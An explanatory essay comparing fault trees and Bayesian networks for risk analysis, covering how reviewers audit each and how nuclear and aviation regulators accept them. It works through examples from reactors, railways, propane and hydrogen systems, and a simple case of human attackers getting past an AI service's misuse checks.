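# Auditability and regulatory acceptance of Bayesian networks compared with fault trees

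## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and what a reviewer checks

Fault trees and Bayesian networks are two ways of calculating the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its causes. Analysts draw both as diagrams and solve them with software. The fault tree is the older tool in safety work. According to Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova (2017), in *Fault Trees and Belief Networks in Risk Modelling*, the Bell Telephone Company proposed it for the US Air Force. It was first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975 to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method in a form that other industries later adopted.

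The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks in the 1980s, building on research into reasoning under uncertainty. They spread to medical diagnosis, insurance and intelligence analysis before many reliability engineers took an interest, so safety regulators have decades of practice in reading fault trees and much less in reading networks. Critics say that a large network hides its assumptions in tables of numbers, while defenders reply that it records dependencies that a fault tree leaves out.

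People who model the risks of the most capable AI systems now face the same choice. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for such systems calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. They held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk.

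### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's update of the 1981 manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) tell the analyst to look at each step for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above. The levels are connected by gates. An OR gate passes the failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate passes it upwards only if all of them do. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, such as a pump failing to start or an operator skipping a step. Each basic event has a probability and either happens or does not.

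An attempt to misuse an AI service, for instance to get help with a cyberattack, might face two checks. An automatic filter screens the request, and a reviewer examines the account behind it. The attempt succeeds only if both miss it, so the fault tree has "misuse succeeds" at the top, an AND gate below it, and two basic events, "filter misses" and "review misses". If each check misses 10% of attempts and the misses are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more or less likely, the probability that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one attempt in a hundred.

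A fault tree is useful even without probabilities, because its logic alone gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The misuse tree has one, the pair of misses. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013; first presented in 1999) works through a larger case, an industrial controller with three parallel channels, two power supplies and a voter that takes the majority output. Its tree has 59 minimal cut sets. Fifty-eight are pairs, such as both power supplies failing, and the other is the voter alone, so a reviewer can see from the list that this one part can bring down the controller.

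An event tree runs forwards in time from an initiating event. It branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, and each path ends in an outcome. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe accidents are. It usually uses event trees to lay out the possible sequences and fault trees to supply the probability that each safeguard fails. For the misuse attempt, the event tree branches at the filter and again at the review. The number at the second branch is the chance that the review misses an attempt *that the filter has already missed*. An analyst who writes 0.10 there has assumed independence again, perhaps without noticing.

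Assuming that failures are independent can make a system look much safer than it is. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if three redundant components all fail, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three components fail together once in a billion cases. If 1% of failures have a common cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the probability is one in a hundred thousand, or ten thousand times higher.

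### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows between them, arranged so that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the node at its tail is the parent. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states; a node without parents has plain probabilities. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets in Safety, Reliability, and Risk Assessments*, give the rule that turns these local tables into a single model of the whole:

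P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The rule is valid only if the arrows are right, because each missing arrow represents an assumption that two variables have no direct influence on each other. The tables also grow quickly. The table for a node with three yes-or-no parents has eight rows, and the table for a node with ten has 1,024.

In the misuse example, skilled attackers are better at both getting past the filter and keeping an account looking innocent. Skill is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several failures more likely. The network has a node "skilled attacker", with arrows to "filter misses" and "review misses". A fourth node, "misuse succeeds", has the two misses as parents, and its table holds only zeros and ones because it acts as the AND gate. Suppose that one attacker in five is skilled, and that each check misses 30% of skilled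 attempts and 5% of the others.

| Attacker | Share of attempts | Filter misses | Review misses | Both miss | Share × both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| All attempts | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | 0.020 |

Each check still misses 10% of attempts overall (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10), so testing either the filter or the review alone would give the same result as before. The probability that both miss has doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02, and nine-tenths of the successful attempts now come from skilled attackers. The network needs five inputs, the share of skilled attackers and four miss rates, while the independent tree needed only two.

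Bayes' theorem also lets us update a network's probabilities with new evidence. Suppose an investigator learns that the filter missed a particular attempt. Skilled attackers account for 0.06 of the filter's 0.10 probability of a miss, so the probability that this attacker is skilled rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability that the review also misses the attempt is now 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, up from 0.10. The inference goes backward along the arrow from attacker to filter, then forward along the arrow from attacker to review.

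Portinale and Bobbio do the same with their controller. They suppose that the whole device has failed after 400,000 hours and calculate how likely each part is to have failed. The probability that a given processor has failed rises from 0.175 to 0.384. Without assuming the device has failed, a digital output unit is less likely to be faulty than an input unit (0.093 against 0.106), but given the failure it is more likely to be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because the design has more redundancy on the input side.

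### Two forms, one answer

Any fault tree converts into a network, and Portinale and Bobbio give the rules. Each basic event becomes a node without parents, and if the same event appears in several places in the tree it still becomes only one node. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains zeros and ones. The converted network reproduces the tree's probabilities, and it can then take on features that an ordinary tree lacks, for example a gate that passes a failure upwards only 70% of the time. (Once gates are uncertain in this way, Portinale and Bobbio note, the idea of a minimal cut set no longer makes sense, and the analyst has to rank complete combinations of working and failed parts instead.)

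The standard way to include the attacker's skill in a fault tree is to add an explicit common-cause event. The most common version is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its partners. If beta is 0.12 for the two checks, then of each check's 0.10 probability of missing, 0.012 comes from the shared cause and 0.088 from causes of its own. The top of the tree becomes an OR gate with two inputs. Either the shared cause defeats both checks (0.012), or each check misses for its own reasons (0.088 × 0.088 ≈ 0.0077). The total is about 0.02, the same as the network's. The tree now takes three numbers as inputs and has two minimal cut sets, the shared cause alone and the pair of separate misses.

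The two totals match because 12% is roughly the value of beta that makes them equal (solving for it gives 12.3%). An analyst who had never seen the network would have to estimate beta from records of past failures, by counting how many affected both checks. If that count were accurate, the tree and the network would agree on every question about the two checks, because the separate and joint probabilities of two yes-or-no events determine all their other probabilities. On the investigator's question above, for example, the tree would also give the review a 0.20 chance of missing after the filter misses. The tree and the network would differ only on questions about the attacker, because the tree has no event for the attacker.

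### Structure, numbers and calculation

A reviewer of either kind of model has to check whether the diagram has the right events and connections, whether the probabilities are sound, and whether the result follows from both. A model that passes two of these checks can still give a badly wrong answer. *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the NRC's guide for reactor operators and applicants, similarly lists systems analysis, parameter estimation and quantification as separate technical elements, each with its own requirements.

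Suppose that, in the misuse example, the reviewers look only at accounts the filter has flagged. An attempt that gets past the filter never reaches them, so the chance that both checks miss is 0.10, the filter's entire miss rate. The network's structure is wrong because it has no arrow from the filter to the review, and adjusting its five numbers can't correct that. The plain fault tree has the same flaw, because the two inputs to its AND gate are really one event.

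A correct diagram can contain wrong numbers. A developer who tested both checks only on ordinary, unskilled attempts would record a miss rate of 5% for each. Those rates would be accurate for the attempts tested, but using them in the independent tree as though they described all attempts would give 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, an eighth of the network's figure. To catch this error, a reviewer needs to know where each number came from.

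The number of possible dependencies also matters. Jackson and colleagues observe that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five, and that most current AI risk models treat all the parameters as independent, which they think is rarely justified. Whether to call this a fault of structure or of numbers is partly a matter of taste. Modelers usually fix it in a network by adding a node or arrow, and often fix it in a tree by adding a probability, such as beta.

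Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova's paper contains a calculation error in its sample fault tree. The top event occurs if event 1 occurs, or if B and C both occur, where B means "event 2 or event 3" and C means "event 3 or event 4". Event 3, which has a probability of 0.03, is therefore enough by itself to cause the top event. But the paper multiplies the probabilities of B and C (0.05 and 0.04) as if the two were independent, obtains 0.002, and reports 0.02 for the top event. The minimal cut sets are {1}, {3} and {2, 4}, which give about 0.05 with the same inputs. The network that the paper derives from this tree has the correct logic, with event 3 linked directly to the top event, so solving it would have exposed the error.

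Analysts usually quantify a fault tree by adding up the probabilities of its minimal cut sets, an approximation that works well when failures are rare. In Portinale and Bobbio's controller, failures are no longer rare after 400,000 hours. The eleven largest cut sets already add up to 0.232, more than the 0.221 that Portinale and Bobbio calculate for the failure of the whole system, because the same processor belongs to several sets and the sum counts some failures twice. The approximation is conservative here, but a reviewer still has to know that the analyst used it.

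### Auditability and regulatory acceptance

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can find, check and challenge every assumption behind a result. It depends on both the model and its documentation. A fault tree is hard to audit if its failure rates have no stated source, even when its gates are simple. A Bayesian network that comes with its probability tables, sources and files may be easy to audit, even if few people have the training to do it.

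Regulatory acceptance is a regulator's willingness to rely on a kind of model when making a decision. A regulator can fund research on a method, or read a report that uses it, without accepting it in this sense. The NRC's guide defines the acceptability of a risk assessment as its ability to support regulatory decisions. For light-water reactors, it ties acceptability to the agency's own technical position, consensus standards from the engineering societies, and peer review by qualified people. If an operator follows the guide, NRC staff can skip an in-depth review of the underlying model and concentrate on its key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns.

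Conversely, a developer might publish a network in full, with a source for every table, and find that no standard covers it and that few qualified people have reviewed one like it. The NRC's guide does not rule out such methods, since compliance is voluntary and the agency will consider other approaches that give a sufficient basis for its findings. But the guide lists novel methods among the circumstances that may call for a more in-depth review, so the developer should expect closer scrutiny of the network's structure, numbers and calculation than a familiar fault tree would get.

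## The case that fault trees are easier to review

People who prefer fault trees make two claims. The first is that the diagram shows the model's logic, so a reviewer can check it one piece at a time. The second is that reviewers' training and standards suit fault trees. When the model is large, one claim can hold without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

### What a reviewer can see in a tree

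The gates of a fault tree have fixed meanings, so a reviewer who knows what AND and OR do can follow the argument before looking at any numbers. Vesely and colleagues describe a fault tree as a qualitative model that the analyst may then quantify, with only one probability needed for each basic event. They also reprint typical failure rates from the Reactor Safety Study, in which a pump fails to start about once in a thousand demands, with a range from three in ten thousand to three in a thousand. A reviewer who finds a figure of one in a million for an ordinary pump can immediately see that it needs justification.

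The rules for constructing fault trees help the reviewer as much as the analyst. Each box must state what the fault is and when it occurs, even if that requires a bigger box. The analyst must define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them, and must describe the event between any two connected gates. Vesely and colleagues think such rules have made tree-building "less of an art and more of a science".

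One of their examples shows how overlooking a cause leaves a branch out of the tree. A signal passes from component A to B and C, either of which can pass it on to D, and D passes it to E. The top event is that E gets no signal. The entry beneath it should be "no output from D", which can happen in two ways: D received nothing, or D received a signal and failed to pass it on. An analyst who writes "no input to D" instead leaves out the failure of D itself, which is enough to defeat the whole system. A reviewer who goes down the tree one level at a time will notice that this failure is missing.

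OR gates allow a similar check. Each input to an OR gate should be a more specific version of its output, as "valve closed by human error" is a more specific version of "valve closed". If an input is instead a cause of the output, an AND gate is probably missing. In the misuse example, "filter misses" can't be an input to an OR gate whose output is "misuse succeeds", because a filter miss alone is not a successful misuse.

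This only works for causes that somebody has thought of. Vesely and colleagues admit that a tree covers "only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". Their diamond symbol marks events that the analyst left undeveloped because they matter little or information is lacking, so reviewers can see the gaps that the analyst knows about. A cause that neither the analyst nor the reviewer has imagined leaves no trace in a fault tree or a Bayesian network.

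Minimal cut sets are probably the best argument that fault trees are easier to review. Vesely and colleagues work through a pressure tank's fault tree, which has 16 basic events and 29 minimal cut sets (five single events and 24 pairs). If the analyst stops listing overstressed parts separately from parts that fail in normal use, only three single events and ten pairs remain. Each cut set can be read as a statement about the plant, such as "if these two parts fail, the tank fails." An engineer who knows the two parts can dispute that statement without understanding the rest of the model. Reviewers can also settle some design questions directly from the list. For example, a rule that no single component may bring down the system means that no cut set may contain just one component.

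An example from AI risk shows why it is worth listing a fault tree's minimal cut sets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a fault tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It gives the branches in a single line of text: AI produces convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect the fakes OR micro-targeting delivers them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify them. Under the usual convention, AND binds before OR, so micro-targeting would be a minimal cut set, enough to destabilise an election with no fakes and no failure of oversight. The intended meaning is presumably that the fakes, the failed detection and one of the two delivery routes are all necessary, which gives two cut sets of three events each. This is only an example in a table, but drawing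 the tree would have forced a choice between the two readings, and listing the cut sets would have exposed the wrong choice.

### Handbooks, standards and peer review

One institutional argument for fault trees is that regulators have long been trained in them. The NRC began running a course on fault tree methods in 1975, and more than 200 staff and contractors had taken it by the time Vesely and colleagues turned the material into the 1981 handbook. NASA's use of the method was less steady. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which put the agency off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. By 2002, they described the NRC's handbook as the leading technical source on fault trees.

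The handbook teaches people to build and read a tree. Whether a whole plant's risk assessment is good enough for a regulatory decision is a separate matter, and here the NRC relies on a standard that two engineering societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, publish jointly (the ASME/ANS standard). The NRC's 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions and clarifications of its own. For accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, the main things a reviewer looks for are these:

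| Part of the assessment | What the NRC expects |
|---|---|
| Accident sequences | Equipment, operator actions and timing, with the dependencies between them |
| System failures | The plant as built and operated, including common-cause failures, human errors and downtime for testing and maintenance |
| Failure probabilities | Estimates from plant records and industry-wide data, with their uncertainty |
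| Human errors | Probabilities that fit the plant and the scenario, and that allow for one error making the next more likely |
| Calculation | A frequency of core damage that stays stable when the analyst keeps more of the small contributions |

None of these expectations mentions fault trees by name, and a Bayesian network could in principle meet them. But the NRC uses terms that presuppose fault trees, as in its rules on dropping small cut sets.

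Qualified peer reviewers first compare the assessment with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses, usually under a procedure from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The industry also has an agreed process for closing their findings. NRC staff then do their own, narrower review when the operator uses the assessment to support an application. Operators must also keep the model current with the plant, and holders of the NRC's combined construction and operating licences must upgrade their assessments every four years until the reactor shuts down permanently.

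A Bayesian network that entered this system would probably count as a new method, for which the NRC has endorsed separate peer review requirements. Acceptance might also take years. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) is a guide for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The agency first issued it in March 2022 for a two-year trial, and the August 2026 revision is also for trial use. If guidance for a different type of reactor takes more than four years to settle, guidance for a different type of model is unlikely to settle faster.

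### Aircraft certification

Fault trees suit the requirements of aviation regulators unusually well. Under the US rule for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. "Extremely improbable" means on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration explains how manufacturers can show this in advisory circular AC 25.1309, whose current version (1B) dates from 2024. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the companion guide to the methods, ARP4761, which it revised in 2023.

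A fault tree addresses both parts of the rule. Its top event is the catastrophic condition, whose probability can be compared with the target, and its list of cut sets shows whether any single failure is enough to cause it. ARP4761 offers fault trees as one method among several. It also includes common mode analysis, in which engineers check whether the events combined under an AND gate are really independent in the aircraft as designed and built. This check limits the aviation case for fault trees, because it is needed only if a reviewer can't judge independence from the diagram.

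### The charge against networks

Supporters of Bayesian networks often describe them as transparent. Touzet and colleagues write that networks make a risk model's assumptions "transparent and auditable", but in their comparison of methods they also warn that the graph is a strong assumption that can be difficult to validate fully. Critics raise three objections about what someone can learn from that graph.

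An arrow in a Bayesian network doesn't show how strong an influence is. In the misuse network, each check missed 30% of attempts by skilled attackers and 5% of attempts by others, and 2% of all attempts got past both checks. If those rates were 14% and 9%, each check would still miss 10% overall, but only about 1.04% of attempts would get past both. If skilled attackers got past each check half the time and the others never did, 5% would get past both. The diagram and the result of testing either check alone are the same in all three cases, but the share of attempts that get past both checks varies by a factor of almost five. A comparable change to a plain fault tree would require altering a gate or one of the few numbers beside it.

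The critics also object that a network's missing arrows are easy to overlook. Each one is a claim that two variables have no direct dependence on each other, but the diagram doesn't mark it. A network with 20 variables and 25 arrows has 190 pairs of variables and therefore 165 such claims, and a reviewer who only follows the arrows will examine none of them.

A fault tree with 20 basic events assumes more than this, since by default it treats all of them as independent. Defenders of fault trees can reply that this is a single assumption, which every trained reviewer knows about and has a procedure for testing. Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to label each component with features such as its manufacturer, location and maintenance, and then search for cut sets whose members all share a feature. If one failure changes the conditions for another, the analyst is supposed to write the second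 event as "B given that A has occurred". I think this reply is good wherever reviewers do the search, but the search only produces candidates, which must then be screened using past experience and engineering judgement. Vesely and colleagues call this final screening the most difficult and time-consuming step.

The last part of the argument is that most of a network's content is in its tables, and reviewers rarely read large tables row by row. This claim about reviewers' habits is hard to prove, but errors can go unnoticed even in small tables. When Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova convert their sample tree into a network, the table for the top event has nine rows instead of eight because one combination of the parents' states appears twice. The error is harmless because both copies have the same entry, but a table with a thousand rows leaves far more room for such errors.

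### Trees with thousands of events

Most of the tree's advantages so far come from small examples. A full model of a nuclear plant has thousands of basic events, and the number of cut sets grows much faster than the number of events. The pressure tank has 24 pairs because any of eight failures on one side of an AND gate can combine with any of three on the other. A safety system with three redundant trains, each of which can fail in 20 ways, has only 60 basic events but 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 minimal cut sets, which is too many for a reviewer to challenge one by one.

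Analysts therefore cut the list short. By 1981, Vesely and colleagues report, they commonly worked out only the single, double and perhaps triple cut sets, because the larger ones took so much computer time. Analysts now usually set a probability below which they discard a cut set. If every event in the three-train system has a probability of one in a thousand, each triple has a probability of one in a billion. A cutoff of one in a hundred million would discard all 8,000 triples, although together they contribute about eight in a million. The NRC therefore expects analysts to choose a cutoff low enough that lowering it further no longer changes the result. A reviewer can check this without reading the discarded cut sets, but that means checking a calculation rather than reading a diagram.

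Peer reviewers also work by sampling. Under the ASME/ANS standard, they examine enough of the assessment to agree on whether it meets each requirement, which takes far less than reading every event. When reviewers check only a sample, confidence in the model depends heavily on their training, the standard they apply and the records they can consult. All of these could be developed for Bayesian networks, but that would take years.

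A readable diagram may still not match the plant. Offshore oil and gas operators in the United Kingdom use bow-tie diagrams, which put causes on the left, consequences on the right and safety barriers in between. Stanley (2026), in *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry*, likens the left half to a fault tree and values bow ties for their transparency. He also points out that they assume the barriers are independent, which the Macondo blowout of 2010 called into question. He informally estimates that a typical installation has about 9,000 safety-critical items on its maintenance system. These items often don't correspond to the parts in the risk calculation or the lines on the bow tie.

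Even at this scale, a fault tree's cut sets can still be ranked by their contribution to the top event, so a reviewer with time for only fifty knows which fifty to read. The rows in a Bayesian network's tables have no such ranking, so a reviewer needs a separate sensitivity analysis to find out which ones matter. The cut set ranking is only as good as the model's assumptions about dependence, though. In the three-train system, a shared cause with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would contribute more than all 8,000 triples combined, but it would appear at the top of the list only if the analyst had included it in the tree.

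## The case that networks show what trees leave out

Defenders of Bayesian networks argue that a fault tree is easy to read partly because it leaves out much of what its builder knew. An AND gate looks the same whether its two inputs are independent or nearly always fail together. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, count interdependence as one of the two basic assumptions behind fault tree calculations, yet the diagram doesn't show it. If the analyst searched for common causes, the record is usually in a separate document.

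Adding an explicit common-cause event, like the beta in the misuse example, only partly answers this. A reviewer could look for evidence about how many attackers are skilled, but the only direct evidence for the value of a beta is a record of past failures, which a new system doesn't have.

Fault trees also handle states between working and failed awkwardly. The analyst has to count a valve that closes too slowly as one or the other. Splitting the valve into several events creates another problem, because those events exclude one another and the usual calculation treats them as independent. Trees also tend to leave human and organisational causes implicit in the failure probabilities. If a company cuts its maintenance staff, dozens of these probabilities may rise a little, and the analyst can raise each one without showing in the tree why they rose together.

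A single cause can even make one accident less likely and another more likely. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of ways to analyse accidents and attacks together, gives the example of a locked door, which keeps intruders out but may also trap people in a fire. An analyst who draws one fault tree for break-ins and another for fire deaths will enter the door in both, with nothing to connect the two entries. In a network, the door is a single node with arrows to both outcomes.

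A modeller who draws an arrow must fill in every row of the probability table for the node it points to, and so must state how much one variable matters to the other. This is probably the strongest argument for networks, though it doesn't help when the modeller leaves an arrow out.

### A train derailment

The best evidence that trees leave things out comes from *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (Bearfield and Marsh, 2005), which reworked an event tree from a study of a proposed upgrade to an urban railway line. The tree starts with a train derailing on open track and branches on seven yes-or-no events, such as whether the carriages fall over, to reach twelve kinds of accident. The tree's original author helped Bearfield and Marsh and could explain which conditions had affected its numbers but did not appear in the diagram.

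Bearfield and Marsh first converted the tree into an equivalent network. They started with an arrow from every earlier event to every later one, which makes 21 arrows for seven events. They then deleted each arrow where the outcome of the earlier event made no difference to the probabilities of the later one on any branch. Only one arrow remained, from "carriages fall over" to "train hits a structure beside the line".

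A careful reader could find this dependence in the tree by comparing the numbers on its branches. But Bearfield and Marsh say they have seen inexperienced users who didn't know that the probabilities on an event tree's branches are conditional. This anecdote is the closest that any comparison in this section comes to evidence about readers.

Some of the 20 deletions give a reviewer no information about railways. Where a path in the tree stops early because later events can't change the outcome, the tree has no probabilities for those events. Bearfield and Marsh fill the gaps with whatever values let them delete the most arrows, and acknowledge that real influences may disappear as a result. A missing arrow in a converted network is therefore not always a considered claim of independence.

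They then asked the tree's author which conditions affect a derailment, and added twelve of them to the network, including the curvature of the track, the train's speed and the density of objects beside the line. The table for one event, whether the derailed train stays clear of adjacent lines and the edge of the track area, has these probabilities:

| Speed at derailment | Straight track | Mild curve | Severe curve |
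|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 mph | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Below 15 mph | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The original tree contained only the 0.29, which was correct for a line with severe curves, but nothing in the tree showed that the figure depended on them. Anyone who reused the tree for a straight line would have put the chance of the train leaving its clearance at 71%, when the author's estimate was 25%.

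The other five entries are new judgements by the same author, so the network makes the conditions visible without adding any data. Still, the exercise led the author to reconsider some of the original probabilities, which is a practical benefit. However, the participants couldn't settle how a train's weight affects its chance of falling over. Some of the twelve conditions also affect whether a train derails in the first place, and Bearfield and Marsh warn that ignoring this could make the risk estimate wrong.

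They kept the tree alongside the network. The network holds the logic connecting events to accidents in a single node's table, and even when they spread that logic over several nodes, they found the tree clearer. They recommend using the network to check the conditional probabilities and the tree to follow the sequences. Their evidence supports this modest proposal reasonably well, but it comes from a comparison with an event tree, and the only person outside the team who worked with the network was the analyst who had built the original.

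### A propane feed system

In *Safety analysis in process facilities*, Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2011) call the Bayesian network "a superior technique" for safety analysis. They list dependent failures and variables with more than two states among the things fault trees can't handle. Khakzad included a version of the paper, with its tables, in a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Rostami, 2012).

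Their example is a system that feeds propane to a processing column. An automatic valve controls the flow, and an operator can close a manual valve if the automatic one fails. Any of five faults can defeat the automatic valve, and either of two can defeat the manual one, so the tree has ten minimal cut sets of two faults each. The tree and the converted network both give a probability of 0.2720 for losing control, as expected from a direct conversion. All events in the example are independent, with no common causes.

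Khakzad and colleagues use the network to update the probabilities after a loss of control. The probability that the operator failed to close the manual valve rises from 0.27 to 0.73. This update is useful, but it doesn't require a network. If the operator fails, control is lost whenever the automatic valve also fails, and the probability of that valve failing is 0.7326. An analyst can therefore calculate the same answer from the tree: 0.2696 × 0.7326 / 0.2720 ≈ 0.73.

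The network becomes more useful when Khakzad and colleagues add an alarm, which can stay silent, sound falsely while the automatic valve is working, or sound correctly after that valve has failed. The operator never closes the manual valve if the alarm is silent, and fails to close it in 7% of false alarms and 1% of genuine ones. They choose the numbers so that the overall probability of "human error" stays at 0.2696. They report that the probability of losing control still falls to 0.1179, and conclude that the alarm helps the operator to intervene.

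But "human error" means something different in the network, which counts the operator's inaction as an error whenever the alarm is silent. The alarm is silent in 26% of cases, nearly always because the automatic valve is working and there is nothing to report. Based on Rostami's figures, about 95% of the "human error" now happens while that valve is working. The entire improvement comes from the operator failing to act only about 2% of the time when the valve has failed, compared with 27% before.

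An ordinary fault tree can represent the same system. The analyst replaces "human error" with two basic events, "alarm stays silent when the automatic valve has failed" and "operator ignores a genuine alarm", each with a probability of about 1%. The resulting tree has eight basic events and 15 minimal cut sets, and gives a probability of 0.115 for losing control. The network's inputs give the same probability, which Rostami prints in a later passage. The tree omits false alarms because they can't contribute to this accident. So for the accident in their example, Khakzad and colleagues are wrong that a tree can't account for the dependence or the three-state alarm.

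The case for networks is stronger when experts disagree. In another version of the model, two experts give different estimates of how the alarm behaves, and the modellers assign the first a weight of 0.60 and the second 0.40. The network has a node for the choice of expert, so both opinions stay in the model. After a loss of control, the second expert's weight rises to about 0.44. An analyst using a fault tree would normally average the two opinions and enter one number, so a reviewer would have to consult the elicitation records to learn that the experts had disagreed.

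Khakzad and colleagues didn't ask reviewers to examine the two models, and they concede that the network's tables may need "a huge amount of data". *Reliability and safety analysis using fault tree and Bayesian networks* (2018) repeats their claims about dependent failures and common causes, and supports them with only one example from the literature.

### Hydrogen refuelling stations

Haugom and Friis-Hansen (2009) write in *Risk Modelling of a Hydrogen Refuelling Station Using a Bayesian Network* that outsiders frequently struggle to verify the probabilistic modelling in traditional risk analyses. They modelled a hydrogen refuelling station as a network, using inputs from a detailed traditional analysis of the station by DNV, a Norwegian risk management company. They then compared the network with the traditional analysis for transparency and for the results each can provide.

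This is the right question, but the abstract describes a comparison by the modellers themselves. It mentions no test in which outsiders tried to verify either model and doesn't say whether the traditional analysis included common causes. The difficulty outsiders have is the reason for the study, so it can't also count as a finding.

Pasman and Rogers, in *QRA Including Utility for Decision Support of H2 Infrastructure Licensing*, model two kinds of refuelling station and three ways of transporting hydrogen. More specifically, they call networks transparent because a modeller can easily display any interim result. In a licensing dispute, this could help an objector find the step that drives the result, but it is less help in judging whether that step is sound. For example, they assume that 80% of catastrophic leaks of compressed hydrogen ignite immediately, although they say there is very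 little hard evidence from hydrogen incidents. A reader could see the 80% in the network but would need the paper to learn how weak its basis is.

DNV's researchers have since built a new network for hydrogen refuelling stations that leaves out a dependence they think probably exists. In *A Bayesian Network Approach to Dynamic Risk Assessment of Hydrogen Refueling Stations*, Das, Skare and Hektor (2025) treat leaks from different pieces of equipment as independent "for simplicity", even though similar conditions could affect several units at once. They acknowledge this in the text and suggest adding the dependence later. In the diagram, however, the omission looks like any other missing arrow, so a reviewer would have to consult the accompanying text to find it, as with a fault tree.

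### The reply from the fault tree side

Khakzad and colleagues compared their network with a plain tree, but fault tree analysts can fairly object that their serious models are rarely that plain. For example, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand: Different modelling methods, similar results* (2015) uses a tree with explicit common-cause events to analyse a safety function with two redundant channels.

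Software can also include some dependent failures in fault trees. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool in which the analyst defines common causes, such as debris from an engine burst, and specifies whether the resulting failures happen at once or in a cascade. The tool then generates fault trees that include these common causes but treat all other faults as independent. Dynamic and dependent tree theory, a method for trees whose basic events depend on one another, appeared in 2023, and *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) generalises it.

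These extensions weaken the claim that trees can't represent dependence, but they also make trees more complex. Supporters of fault trees therefore can't claim both the readability of a plain tree and the completeness of an extended one. Supporters of networks are unfair to trees when they compare a carefully built network with a tree that nobody has checked for common causes.

The other part of the reply is that an arrow is harder to justify than to add. Das and colleagues note that modellers can struggle to tell causes from correlations and often have to rely on expert judgement. An arrow based on one person's hunch looks the same as one based on twenty years of accident records. If Bearfield and Marsh had added train weight, as either heavy or light, to the causes of a carriage falling over, they would have doubled the size of that table without having any agreed numbers to put in it.

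Unsupported arrows are also harder to guard against than overlooked common causes. Reviewers are trained to look for a missed common cause and know that it usually makes a system look too safe, whereas an unsupported arrow can move the result in either direction. In the propane example, the new arrows cut the estimated probability of losing control by more than half, based on numbers the modellers chose. The equivalent fault tree would depend on the same choices, but it would show them as two basic events at 1% each, next to a manual valve that fails 14% of the time. A reviewer could then ask why the alarm and the operator are so much more reliable than the valve.

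## Keeping the trees and adding networks: practice in aviation and nuclear power

Some analysts keep event trees and fault trees for equipment and accident sequences, because reviewers already know how to read them, and add Bayesian networks only for underlying human and organizational causes, such as training, time pressure and the quality of procedures. Bearfield and Marsh did something similar when they kept the derailment tree beside their network. Ali Mosleh of the University of Maryland and his colleagues went further with hybrid causal logic, which joins trees and networks in a single calculation. They developed it using aviation as their main case.

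### Three layers

The top layer is an event sequence diagram, which does the same job as an event tree. In *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore risk analysis*, Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009) apply the method to an example from the Norwegian oil and gas industry. A technician fits a flange (the collar that connects two pipes) wrongly during maintenance. The technician's own check, a third-party inspection and a leak test could each catch the mistake before the process restarts. Oil or gas escapes only if all three miss it.

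The middle layer has a fault tree for each check. The leak test misses the mistake if the maintenance programme doesn't require a test, if nobody does the required test, or if the test is done but the leak goes unnoticed. The other two trees have the same structure. Each tree has three basic events, so there are 27 minimal cut sets for a release, each consisting of the badly fitted flange and one basic event from every tree.

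The bottom layer is a network whose outer nodes are the basic events. Each has two states, failure and success, so that it fits the trees. Influences such as time pressure, the technician's experience and the layout of the flange have arrows pointing to these nodes. A plain tree would have only a probability for "technician fails to detect the mistake", while the network also shows which influences that probability depends on.

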